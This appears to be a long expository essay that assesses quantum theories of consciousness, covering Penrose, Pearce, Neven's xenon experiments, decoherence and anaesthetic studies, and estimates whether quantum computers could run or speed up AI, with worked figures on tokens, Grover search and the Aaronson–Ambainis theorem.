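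Even if Penrose is right, an ordinary quantum computer would not have human understanding, because it can't compute any function that a classical machine can't. *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* explains that in Penrose's theory, something like quantum computing takes place in the brain, but for conscious processes it has to end in a non-computable collapse. IBM's planned quantum computer, Blue Jay, would lack human understanding for the same reason a GPU cluster would. Penrose's argument therefore implies that neither classical nor quantum computers would be enough for general AI, which would need a machine based on physics that nobody has yet discovered.

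### Pearce and the binding problem

When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, but the person experiences one moving red ball. The binding problem is the question of how the brain brings these features together. Part of it concerns information, since the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Pearce is interested in the other part, which is how separate groups of neurons produce a single experience.

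Pearce thinks experience is a basic feature of the physical world, so that even very small things have traces of it. If neurons were separate classical objects, he argues, a brain would contain billions of tiny experiences but no single mind, just as a crowd of people has no single mind. A superposition of many neurons would be one physical state, which can't be divided into separate states of its parts. He therefore thinks a unified experience is such a superposition. Unlike Penrose, he relies on standard quantum mechanics and needs no new kind of collapse. He accepts that each superposition would last far less than a trillionth of a second. He has proposed looking for signs of interference in networks of living neurons.

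Pearce predicts from this that digital computers will never be conscious in any interesting way and will never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. As evidence that binding is useful, he points to people who have partly lost it. Patients with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and those with akinetopsia can't see motion, which makes it dangerous to cross a road. But these conditions usually result from brain damage, which also disrupts information processing, so they don't show that unified experience contributes anything beyond that processing.

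Classical machines should have similar difficulties if Pearce is right. Yet driverless taxis, which run on classical chips, follow dozens of cars, cyclists and pedestrians at once and predict where each will go. Their software solves the information part of the problem by storing the position, speed and type of each object together.

Classical AI has made binding errors. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that their image generator DALL·E 2 often mixed up the colours of objects in requests such as a red cube on top of a blue one. The errors came from the way the model represented text and images. Later image generators, which also run on GPUs, handle such requests much better.

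Pearce could stress the word "efficiently". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, much less than the computers in a driverless car use. But that difference has ordinary causes, including the energy that chips use to move data between memory and processors, and nobody has traced any of it to a lack of unified experience. He could also restrict the prediction to tasks such as exploring one's own states of consciousness. A machine without consciousness would certainly be at a disadvantage there, but it could still do most of the intellectual work people do. Pearce's claim looks wrong as a prediction about everyday perception and action. The narrower version may be right, but it does not rule out general AI on classical chips.

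### Consciousness when a superposition forms

Neven and colleagues take from Penrose the idea that quantum processes underlie consciousness, but they drop the role he gives gravity and move the conscious moment from the collapse of a superposition to its formation. They changed the timing because linking experience to collapse causes a problem with entangled qubits. Suppose three entangled qubits are far apart and someone measures one of them. If the collapse gave all three an experience, the person could send Morse code to the others faster than light by choosing when to measure the first. If only the first qubit to collapse had an experience, there might be no fact about which one it was, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events.

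In the new theory, three qubits that change from 000 to 111 experience nothing, since they go from one definite state to another. If they enter an entangled superposition of 100, 010 and 001, there is one experience, and its content is one of these three patterns. If each qubit enters a superposition without entanglement, there are three separate, very simple experiences. Entanglement would thus solve the binding problem in a way similar to Pearce's, by determining which parts belong to the same mind.

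The theory implies that consciousness is extremely common. A single Hadamard gate acting on a qubit that starts at 0 would create a minimal conscious moment. Superpositions also form constantly in ordinary matter, including the electrons in a GPU's transistors. Neven and colleagues conclude that today's AI can't be conscious because its computations are those of a Turing machine with random numbers. But that describes the program, and their theory is about the hardware's physical states. They would have to explain why the superpositions in a neuron are connected to a person's thoughts but those in a chip aren't connected to the AI's.

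They also have an argument about free choice. Behaviour that keeps an organism healthy tends to feel good, and harmful behaviour tends to feel bad. If organisms were deterministic machines, they argue, evolution would not have favoured this match, because feelings would make no difference to behaviour. They suggest that an organism uses the formation of a superposition to choose what happens next. But feelings could also affect behaviour in a deterministic brain. If pain is a brain state that makes an animal pull away from a flame, evolution can favour animals that feel it in the right situations, even if they could not have acted otherwise.

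The theory's claim about AI appears near the end of the paper: "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious." Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and co-author of the paper, has doubts about the quantum part. The Allen Institute's *quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* quotes his view that the brain is "wet and warm, hardly conducive to subtle quantum interactions", but he joined the project because he thinks the idea is worth testing.

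### Xenon, organoids and a link to a quantum computer

The tests start with xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic although it hardly reacts with anything. Some xenon isotopes have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet and could let it serve as a qubit, while others have none. In 2018, Li and colleagues gave each of four isotopes to 20 mice, together with a low dose of the anaesthetic isoflurane. They measured the xenon concentration at which half the mice could no longer turn over after being placed on their backs. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026) reports that this concentration was about 15% for isotopes without spin and 22% for those with spin.

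The mice needed almost 50% more of the isotopes with spin, making them about a third less potent. Neighbouring isotopes differ in mass by less than 1%, and their chemistry is nearly identical. Neven and colleagues suggest that the spins might join superpositions in the brain and enrich the animal's experience, which would counteract the anaesthetic. They also stress that the result needs repeating.

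The researchers planned to repeat the xenon experiment on brain organoids, which are pieces of human brain tissue two or three millimetres across, grown from stem cells. Each has about 100,000 neurons, and electrodes or optical sensors can record its activity in detail. Tests on organoids can show only whether the isotopes affect nerve cells differently, not whether anyone is conscious. The second set of experiments would use fruit flies, which also have about 100,000 neurons and are cheap enough to test in large numbers. Xenon doesn't fully anaesthetise flies at normal air pressure, so the researchers would raise the pressure until the flies stopped moving and compare the isotopes.

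The results do not appear to have come out yet. In early 2026, Spiropulu and Neven wrote that early data showed a difference between isotopes but were "still unpublished". A March review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, also described the results as forthcoming. In May, Wang and Ozturk proposed an explanation that still relied on the 2018 finding in mice, and they warned that everything depended on whether it could be reproduced. A team in Arizona will also study xenon isotopes as part of a research group that Google chose, according to the Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group* (2026).

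A confirmed difference between the xenon isotopes would be a remarkable discovery about anaesthetics, but it might have nothing to do with superpositions in the mind. Wang and Ozturk explain it by chirality. Proteins and many other molecules in cells are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images, and such molecules let electrons with one spin direction pass more easily than electrons with the other. If a similar effect applies to xenon nuclei, isotopes with spin might reach their target in the brain in different amounts than isotopes without it. Wang and Ozturk's model reproduces the mouse data without any long-lasting superposition. They propose testing it without using brains, by measuring whether the isotopes dissolve differently in oil and by comparing chiral membranes with membranes made of non-chiral molecules.

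Another planned experiment would connect two qubits through a piece of living matter, such as a microtubule or a nerve cell, with no direct link between them. If the qubits became entangled, the material in between must have behaved quantum mechanically. Entangling them this way would be hard at room temperature, and success with a nerve cell would show only that the cell can carry entanglement, not that it normally uses it.

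Neven and colleagues think the decisive test would be to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience became richer. The Allen Institute reports that Koch thinks this is unlikely in his lifetime. Entanglement with a distant object can't by itself change the results of measurements on the brain alone, just as entanglement gave the trading program in New York no information about London's signal. What a person says is one such result, so if they reported a richer experience, the link must also have changed the state of the brain itself. Researchers would therefore need a careful control to rule out that the same change would have produced the same report without entanglement.

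### How long a superposition could last in the brain

The best-known physical objection is decoherence, the destruction of a superposition by its surroundings. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all these ions would be in two places at once, and a collision between one of them and a water molecule could be enough to reveal where the ion was and so destroy the superposition. Tegmark estimated that this superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules he got 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is still ten billion times shorter than the millisecond that the fastest relevant brain processes take.

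In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had used the wrong model of a microtubule. As *Quantum Models of Mind* explains, they accepted his result for whole neurons. But his calculation for microtubules was about waves travelling along the tube, whereas Orch OR relies on superpositions of the tubulins. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superpositions would last much longer. They added that energy from the cell's metabolism might protect the superpositions, and that a gel of the protein actin around the microtubules might give further protection by ordering the nearby water.

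| Superposition | Estimate by | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | About 10⁻²⁰ |
| Microtubule | Tegmark | About 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, corrected model | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule surrounded by actin gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Even the upper end of the corrected range is 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the original theory. Only the estimate with the gel is long enough, and nobody has measured such protection in a living neuron. The later version of Orch OR needs only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which the corrected estimates allow. But it needs about 50,000 times as many tubulins in one superposition, and large superpositions are generally harder to protect than small ones. Its defenders must also explain how ten million collapses a second produce thoughts that take several tenths of a second. They suggest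 that vibrations at slightly different frequencies combine into slower beats, as two musical notes can.

Engineers cool many qubits close to absolute zero and shield them, but decoherence still causes errors. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) compares these conditions with those in a warm brain and argues that quantum computing there is very implausible. Quantum effects do occur elsewhere in biology, and the magnetic sense of some birds may depend on the spins of electrons. These effects involve small groups of molecules, which is very different from a joint state of billions of tubulins.

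Tegmark's figures do not rule out every kind of qubit in the brain. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms as qubits, because they interact much less with their surroundings than moving ions do. Related experiments found that two isotopes of lithium affect behaviour differently, but one is about a sixth heavier than the other, so the difference may come from mass instead of spin. Xenon is better for testing spin because the masses of its isotopes differ by a smaller percentage.

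### Anaesthetics and microtubules

According to Hameroff's theory, anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, so drugs that stabilise microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly exposed each rat to 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. Seven of the eight took longer, and if the drug had no effect, the chance of such a large difference would be about 0.2%. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

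The weakness is that every measurement with the drug came after the measurements without it, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over a longer series of sessions. After a break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the rats that had received the drug. When the researchers left out eight unusual measurements, the plausible range for the drug's effect fell from 37–109 seconds to 13–43 seconds, so tolerance might explain all of it. However, the eight rats given the drug had shown no sign of tolerance before they received it. A second group with the same schedule and only dummy injections would have shown how much of the slowing was due to tolerance.

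Ma and Wang report that a mouse study using several microtubule drugs broadly confirmed the effect. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that tested the rats, calls the confirmation dramatic. The evidence from people is mixed. Khan and colleagues report that surgical patients who had received a related type of chemotherapy needed more opioids but not more anaesthetic.

Anaesthetics may well act partly on microtubules. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* argues that they do so by disrupting an entangled state of many microtubules. The animal experiments can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* favours a quantum account, but it points out that microtubules carry supplies to the synapses. A drug that affects this transport could change how neurons signal to each other without involving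 entanglement.

Optical experiments test quantum effects more directly. When researchers shine ultraviolet light on microtubules in solution, energy moves between molecules of tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin. It travels about 6.6 nanometres, farther than a simple classical model predicts. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. A single tubulin unit is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy doesn't cross even one unit. Orch OR requires billions of them to act together. Another group found that large networks of tryptophan in microtubules can emit light cooperatively, which makes them brighter. These results come from samples outside the brain and involve ultraviolet light, which is scarce inside the skull.

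In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argued that the evidence now justifies measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly. It also proposed testing whether anaesthetics weaken the cooperative light at the doses doctors use, and whether the effect reverses when the drug is gone. A positive result would make Hameroff's account of anaesthesia more credible, but it would not settle whether quantum coherence occurs in living neurons and lasts long enough to affect thought.

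### What a quantum brain would mean for AI

Even if the brain uses superpositions, intelligence might not require them. Some birds may find north using a quantum reaction in their eyes, but a hiker can find it with a compass. Evolution may have used a quantum process because the right molecules were available, even though engineers can achieve the same result without one.

The inference from brains to AI would be stronger if the brain used quantum computing to solve some essential problem exponentially faster than any classical machine could. People should then have an advantage over classical AI that grows quickly with problem size. Researchers could look for this with behavioral tests that give people and machines larger and larger versions of the same task. People are poor at factoring and show no sign of such an advantage there.

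Consciousness and competence are also separate questions. Someone with a bad toothache is intensely conscious without doing anything intelligent, as Neven and colleagues observe, and a classical AI might be highly intelligent without feeling anything. It could pass every test of the intellectual work that people do, because such tests measure the quality of proofs, programs and decisions. This applies even to work that may seem to require feelings, such as comforting a grieving client, because the client can judge only what the AI says and does, and a machine could learn that from examples.

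Neven's theory could still influence which hardware people choose. If it is right, someone who wants to create a conscious AI would need quantum processors, and someone who wants to avoid creating an AI that can suffer would have a reason to stay with GPUs.

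## Whether quantum computers can do general-purpose work at useful speed

A fault-tolerant quantum computer with enough qubits could run any program that a GPU can, so the objection on Manifold that quantum computers are not general-purpose machines is wrong in principle. But such a machine would run most programs billions of times more slowly than a GPU, so it would be useful only where a quantum algorithm needs far fewer steps than a classical one.

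### Running a classical program on qubits

Classical chips are built from simple gates such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A quantum computer can't apply AND directly because its gates have to be reversible. If AND outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and there is no way to tell which.

The Toffoli gate solves this by keeping its inputs. It acts on three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. If it starts at 1, it ends up as the opposite of AND, called NAND. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. Applying the Toffoli gate a second time restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

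Each of these gates needs a fresh third bit, so a long program leaves behind many intermediate results. The machine can reset the qubits holding them if the program is purely classical, but not within a quantum algorithm, because a leftover record of an intermediate value prevents interference, as measuring the qubit between two Hadamard gates does. The usual solution is to run the program, copy the answer to spare qubits, and run the program backwards to clear everything else. This roughly doubles the number of gates.

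Copying the answer works because its bits have definite values. If a second qubit starts at 0, a gate that flips it when the first is 1 turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. But if the first qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the same gate produces an entangled pair with equal amplitudes for 00 and 11. Two independent copies would have equal amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11. No gate can copy every unknown state.

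The ban on copying quantum states would not affect a language model running on qubits, since its numbers are ordinary bits. But *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* lists the ban among the reasons quantum neural networks might turn out worse than classical ones.

### The classical computers inside a quantum computer

A fault-tolerant quantum computer needs a decoder, a classical program that identifies its errors. For some gates, software can keep a list of the errors and adjust the final result. But a Toffoli gate on error-corrected qubits usually involves a measurement partway through, and the corrected result determines what the machine does next. The decoder therefore has to finish while the computation is still running.

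*Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) explains that the decoder's workload grows with the number of logical qubits, because more logical qubits produce more measurements. GPUs suit this work because they can work on many decoding problems at once.

In December 2026, Quantinuum announced what it believes is the first universal, fault-tolerant computation guided by a GPU decoder in real time. Citing the company's press release, Rehman (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that Quantinuum connected its Helios machine to an Nvidia Grace Hopper system and combined two error-correcting codes. One fits eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones, which saves qubits but makes errors harder to identify. At seven points, Helios's next operation depended on the decoder's result, so the computation had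 2⁷ = 128 possible paths.

In a separate test, GPU decoding reduced the logical error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. Despite this fifteenfold improvement, a computation with 100 such layers would have only about an even chance of finishing without an error. The researchers present their work as a small-scale demonstration, and they did the final decoding of their most complex Toffoli test afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026).

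Larger machines may not need a GPU cluster for decoding. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) proposes a single ordinary processor for a machine that performs about a million operations. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, instead expect decoding to take thousands of processor cores. In either case, the quantum computer includes a classical computer that runs ordinary programs much faster than the quantum hardware does.

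### One token on a quantum computer

A simple language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10¹¹ multiplications and as many additions per token. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about 2n² Toffoli gates. It treats additions as free, which favours the quantum computer.

The number of Toffoli gates needed for a multiplication depends on the precision of the numbers. A standard 16-bit number has 10 bits for its significant digits, so a multiplication takes 200 gates. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in AI, has only 7, which reduces the count to about 100. At that rate, one token takes 10¹³ gates.

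Toffoli gates are slow because the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting code, has no direct way to perform them. The machine first has to prepare a special three-qubit state in a part of the chip called a factory, and each gate uses up one of these states. Babbush and colleagues estimate that preparing a state takes 5.5 × d rounds of error checks, where d, the code distance, measures how much protection the code gives. With d = 30 and one microsecond per round, a superconducting machine with one factory would take about 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate. A trapped-ion machine would take about 17 milliseconds, roughly a hundred times longer.

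One token would take 32 years at 10,000 Toffoli gates a second, or nearly four months at a million a second. The table below gives the results for specific machines. The first two rows use the gate times from Babbush and colleagues and 100 Toffoli gates per multiplication, and the last two use the speeds that Hoefler and colleagues give for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Multiply-adds per second | Time for one token |
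|---|---|---|
| Trapped ions, one factory | 0.6 | 5,400 years |
| Superconducting qubits, one factory | 59 | 54 years |
| Future machine with 10,000 logical qubits | 10,500 | 110 days |
| One Nvidia A100 GPU | 195 trillion | 0.5 milliseconds |

The future machine in the third row is an optimistic guess at what might exist in the coming decades. It performs a logical gate in 10 microseconds, can act on all its qubits at once, and can connect any two of them directly. No known error-correction scheme allows all of this without a substantial slowdown. The GPU, by contrast, came out in 2020, and newer GPUs are several times faster.

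The half-millisecond figure assumes the GPU runs at its peak speed, and a real chatbot is slower. To produce one token for a single user, the hardware has to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 200 GB, which would take about 0.16 seconds to read at the A100's memory speed. The model would not fit on one A100, so several would have to share it. Companies get closer to the peak by serving many users at once, but even at 0.16 seconds per token, the GPU would be about 60 million times faster than the future quantum computer.

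The processors that decode the quantum computer's errors could also do the job faster than the quantum computer. If 3,000 cores each did three billion multiply-adds a second, they could do the arithmetic for one token in about 11 milliseconds.

A single token would also take a very large computation by quantum computing standards. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses, such as chemistry and materials science, will need between 10⁹ and 10¹² quantum operations. One token needs at least ten times the top of that range, and 10,000 times the billion gates that IBM plans for Blue Jay.

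Present machines are even slower. Judging by the decoder tests on Helios, one round of error checks takes a few milliseconds, whereas Babbush and colleagues assume a tenth of a millisecond in their estimate for trapped ions. In *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, Ivezic (2026) considers speed the main constraint now that Helios has achieved very low error rates.

### What more hardware would change

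A larger quantum computer could have more factories and do many multiplications at once. Babbush and colleagues estimate that extra factories could make a superconducting machine 10 to 100 times faster. Beyond that, the other gates and moving states around the chip limit its speed.

The future machine in the table already has enough factories to do 21 multiplications at a time. About 9.5 million such machines would have to share the work to produce one token per second. At the roughly 1,900 physical qubits per logical qubit that Hoefler and colleagues use, each machine would have about 19 million physical qubits, for a total of around 180 trillion.

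Adding more machines would eventually stop helping, because each layer of the model needs the output of the previous one. Each multiplication takes 200 steps of 10 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers, each with five multiplications in a row, a token takes at least a second, no matter how many qubits are available.

Faster qubits would help more, but there is little reason to expect them to become as fast as transistors. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US government workshop, current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform basic operations at a higher rate than classical chips. Any advantage must therefore come from needing fewer operations. Photonic quantum computers, which use particles of light as qubits, might be faster than superconducting ones, but they have other drawbacks.

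### Quantum shortcuts for an AI's own arithmetic

The token calculation assumes that the quantum computer does the same arithmetic as a GPU, but a quantum algorithm could take fewer steps. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* examines several candidate algorithms and estimates that a quantum computer performs about 10¹³ times fewer operations than GPUs for the same money. Its gates are about 1,000 times slower than a GPU's operations, error correction slows it down another hundredfold, and a dollar buys about 100 million times as much parallel computing on GPUs.

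Multiplying two N × N matrices in the ordinary way takes about N³ steps. A quantum algorithm can do it approximately in about N² steps. This speedup is a factor of N, so the matrices would need about 10¹³ rows before the quantum computer caught up, even if loading the numbers took no time. By comparison, Meta's largest Llama 3 model has a width of about 16,000.

The quantum method for attention, the step in which tokens influence one another, saves even less. Its advantage for N tokens is at most about √N, so a text would need around 10²⁶ tokens to offset a handicap of 10¹³. The entire training data of a large language model is about 10¹³ tokens.

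A much larger speedup is possible in theory for training. In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed turning a whole training run into one very large system of linear equations and solving it on a quantum computer. Under certain conditions, the time required would grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters, while the time for the best classical method grows with the number itself.

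Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, included the time needed to prepare the input, correct errors and read out the trained parameters. They found that the quantum computer would be faster only for models with more than 10²⁰ parameters and training runs of more than 10¹⁹ seconds. Such a model would be a billion times larger than one with 100 billion parameters, and training it would take over 20 times the age of the universe.

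Wolf and colleagues had to use an older, slower equation solver than the one Liu's team proposed, because nobody had published a detailed hardware estimate for the newer one. A better solver could lower these figures, but they would have to fall enormously to matter for any real model.

### How Grover search works

Many other proposals for quantum AI rely on Grover's algorithm, which finds the right item among N possibilities in about √N steps. It needs a circuit that recognises the right item, for example by checking whether a code opens a lock.

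The algorithm starts with an equal amplitude for each item and then repeats two operations. First, the checking circuit flips the sign of the right item's amplitude. Then every amplitude is reflected about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. With four items, one repetition is enough:

| Stage | Right item | Each wrong item |
|---|---|---|
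| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the sign flip | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| After reflection about the average, 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

A measurement now gives the right item with certainty after a single check. A classical computer might need three checks to find it.

With more items, each repetition raises the right item's amplitude by about 2/√N at first. Bringing the amplitude close to 1 takes about 0.785 × √N repetitions, or about 785 for a million items. Random guessing is slower because each guess adds only 1/N to the probability of success, whereas Grover's algorithm adds to the amplitude, and the probability is the amplitude squared. Further repetitions would shrink the amplitude again, so the machine has to stop at the right time.

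The checking circuit has to run on qubits in every repetition. If evaluating one possibility takes thousands of Toffoli gates, the machine has to perform all those gates about 785 times to search a million possibilities.

### The problem size at which Grover search wins

Suppose a classical computer takes time t to check one item, and a quantum computer takes r times as long. Ignoring small constants, searching N items takes N × t on the classical computer and √N × r × t on the quantum one. The two times are equal when √N = r, or N = r², and both searches then take r² × t. A quantum computer that is a million times slower per check is therefore faster overall only when there are more than a trillion items to search.

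If the classical search runs on S processors at once, the handicap grows from r to r × S. The required problem size grows by a factor of S², and the break-even time by a factor of S. This is a serious problem for quantum search because most searches are easy to divide among processors.

Babbush and colleagues calculated how long two examples would take on a superconducting quantum computer. The first is a very simple check that needs only 100 Toffoli gates. It would take 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one classical core. They doubt that any interesting check needs so few gates. The second is a more realistic optimisation problem with 512 variables, where one step of simulated annealing would take 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the classical core.

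| Task | Classical speedup from parallel processors | Classical steps at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest check | 1 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 hours |
| Simplest check | 1 million | 2.7 × 10²³ | 280 years |
| Simulated annealing | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 320 days |
| Simulated annealing | 1 million | 4 × 10²⁷ | 880,000 years |

The break-even time is 2.4 hours against a single classical core, but even most laptops have several. Against 3,000 cores, about as many as the quantum computer might need for decoding, the break-even time is close to a year.

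Hoefler and colleagues calculated how complicated each check could be if a quantum computer were to beat a single specialised classical chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit was 68 simple logic operations, which is a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs and too few for any useful check.

Quantum computers compare better on problems that can't be divided among processors. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a check could contain several thousand multiplications if the classical chip could do only one operation at a time. They call this case "extremely unrealistic" because chips can do at least part of most checks in parallel.

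AI developers run searches, for example to find the best training settings. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* estimates that Grover's algorithm would help only if there were about 10²⁴ or more settings to try. The largest such search its authors knew of covered several hundred.

### Faster error correction and larger speedups

The break-even time falls quickly if quantum gates become faster, because it depends on the square of the time per check. Babbush and colleagues recalculated the annealing example with a classical speedup of 1,000 from parallel processors. Making Toffoli gates ten times faster reduced the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years. Making them a hundred times faster reduced it to 32 days, and a thousand times faster to 7.7 hours. They think the thousandfold improvement would probably require a major breakthrough.

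A larger speedup helps even more. With a cubic speedup, a task that takes M steps on the quantum computer takes M³ on a classical one, and with a quartic speedup it takes M⁴. The next table shows how the annealing example would change if algorithms with these speedups existed.

| Speedup | One classical core | Classical speedup of 1,000 | Classical speedup of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
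| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Few quartic speedups are known, and nobody expects one for this problem. But the table shows why researchers now look for speedups greater than quadratic, and why exponential speedups, such as those for factoring and some molecular simulations, can outweigh a slowdown by a factor of many billions.

Newer studies mostly agree about quadratic speedups. Bitcoin mining is close to an ideal case for Grover's algorithm, because miners search for an input that makes a fixed function produce a rare kind of output. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) nevertheless finds that classical hardware is faster and cheaper. It also cites research that reached similar conclusions about searches used to attack newer types of encryption.

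The most encouraging recent estimate is for an algorithm with a more than quadratic speedup. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) studies quantum versions of random walks, which are used to sample from complicated probability distributions. On optimistic hardware that performs a physical operation in 20 nanoseconds, the quantum computer overtakes the classical method in less than a day, about a million times sooner than with the best earlier quantum-walk method. Slower operations would delay that point. If such algorithms work for sampling problems that matter to AI, quantum processors could become useful for more than chemistry and codebreaking.

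### A faster classical algorithm for 3-SAT

A quantum algorithm also has to beat the best classical algorithm, which may need far fewer steps than trying every possibility. One example is 3-SAT, a logic problem to which many scheduling and design problems can be reduced. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so plain Grover search takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

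In 1999, Uwe Schöning published a method for classical computers that needs fewer steps than plain Grover search. It starts from random settings and repeatedly changes a variable in a condition that fails. For n variables, it takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps. With 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10¹², compared with 10¹⁵ for plain Grover search. A quantum computer could apply Grover's idea to Schöning's method and reduce the number of steps to about 1.15ⁿ.

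In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found classical algorithms that take only 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. For large enough problems, these algorithms therefore beat both plain Grover search and the quantum version of Schöning's method.

This does not show that the new algorithms are fast enough to use in practice. To judge that, we would need their running times on problems of realistic size. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power of 20n/log₂n steps would also count as 2^o(n), but it would beat plain Grover search only on problems with more than a trillion variables. Companies already solve many large practical instances with ordinary software, which exploits patterns that Grover search ignores. The discovery matters more as a warning that a quantum speedup over the best known classical algorithm can disappear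 when someone finds a better classical one.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The theorem proved in November 2026 covers all possible algorithms of a certain kind, so a cleverer algorithm can't overturn it. It applies when a computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits. Each read of the string is called a query. A classical query reads one bit, while a quantum query can act on a superposition of positions. The theorem concerns only the number of queries, not any other work the computer does.

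*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives an explicit limit on how many queries a quantum algorithm can save. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string and answers yes with a probability that depends on the string. Then a classical algorithm can estimate this probability to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of strings, with at most (4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries. For fixed ε and δ, this bound grows as the eighth power of T, so an exponential saving in queries is impossible for most random strings.

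The proof relies on the fact that, after T queries, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. For example, a quantum computer can tell with one query whether two bits x and y differ. Its probability of answering yes is x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The degree is 2 because the term xy multiplies two bits.

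Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial of low degree has an influential bit, unless the polynomial's value is almost the same for all strings. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. If the conjecture is true, a classical computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating this until the remaining bits hardly affect the polynomial's value.

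Majority voting shows why the degree has to be low. If a million and one people vote at random, either side is equally likely to win, but the chance that any particular vote decides the result is less than one in a thousand, so no bit has much influence. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the polynomial for majority voting has a very high degree.

Turturean proved that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where d is the polynomial's degree and v is its variance, which measures how much its value varies between strings. Earlier general results allowed the influence to shrink exponentially with the degree, so they did not rule out exponential quantum savings.

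The main idea in the proof is to use certificates, which are sets of bits that guarantee the answer whatever the other bits are. Every certificate for yes must disagree with every certificate for no on at least one bit, since otherwise a single string could contain both. If most strings have small certificates, some bits must often be involved in these disagreements, and those bits should have a large influence.

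Turturean made this precise with fractional certificates, which give each bit a weight instead of including it or leaving it out. Other researchers had already shown that polynomials of low degree have fractional certificates with small total weight. Turturean added an inequality that links this total weight to the influence of the bits. The inequality works for yes-or-no functions, so the proof applies it to whether the polynomial exceeds a given threshold, then combines the results for all thresholds.

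The Anthropic model produced the mathematical statements and the proof. It had a complete proof on the third day with an exponent of 22, which it later improved to 7. The proof assistant Lean has checked the final version.

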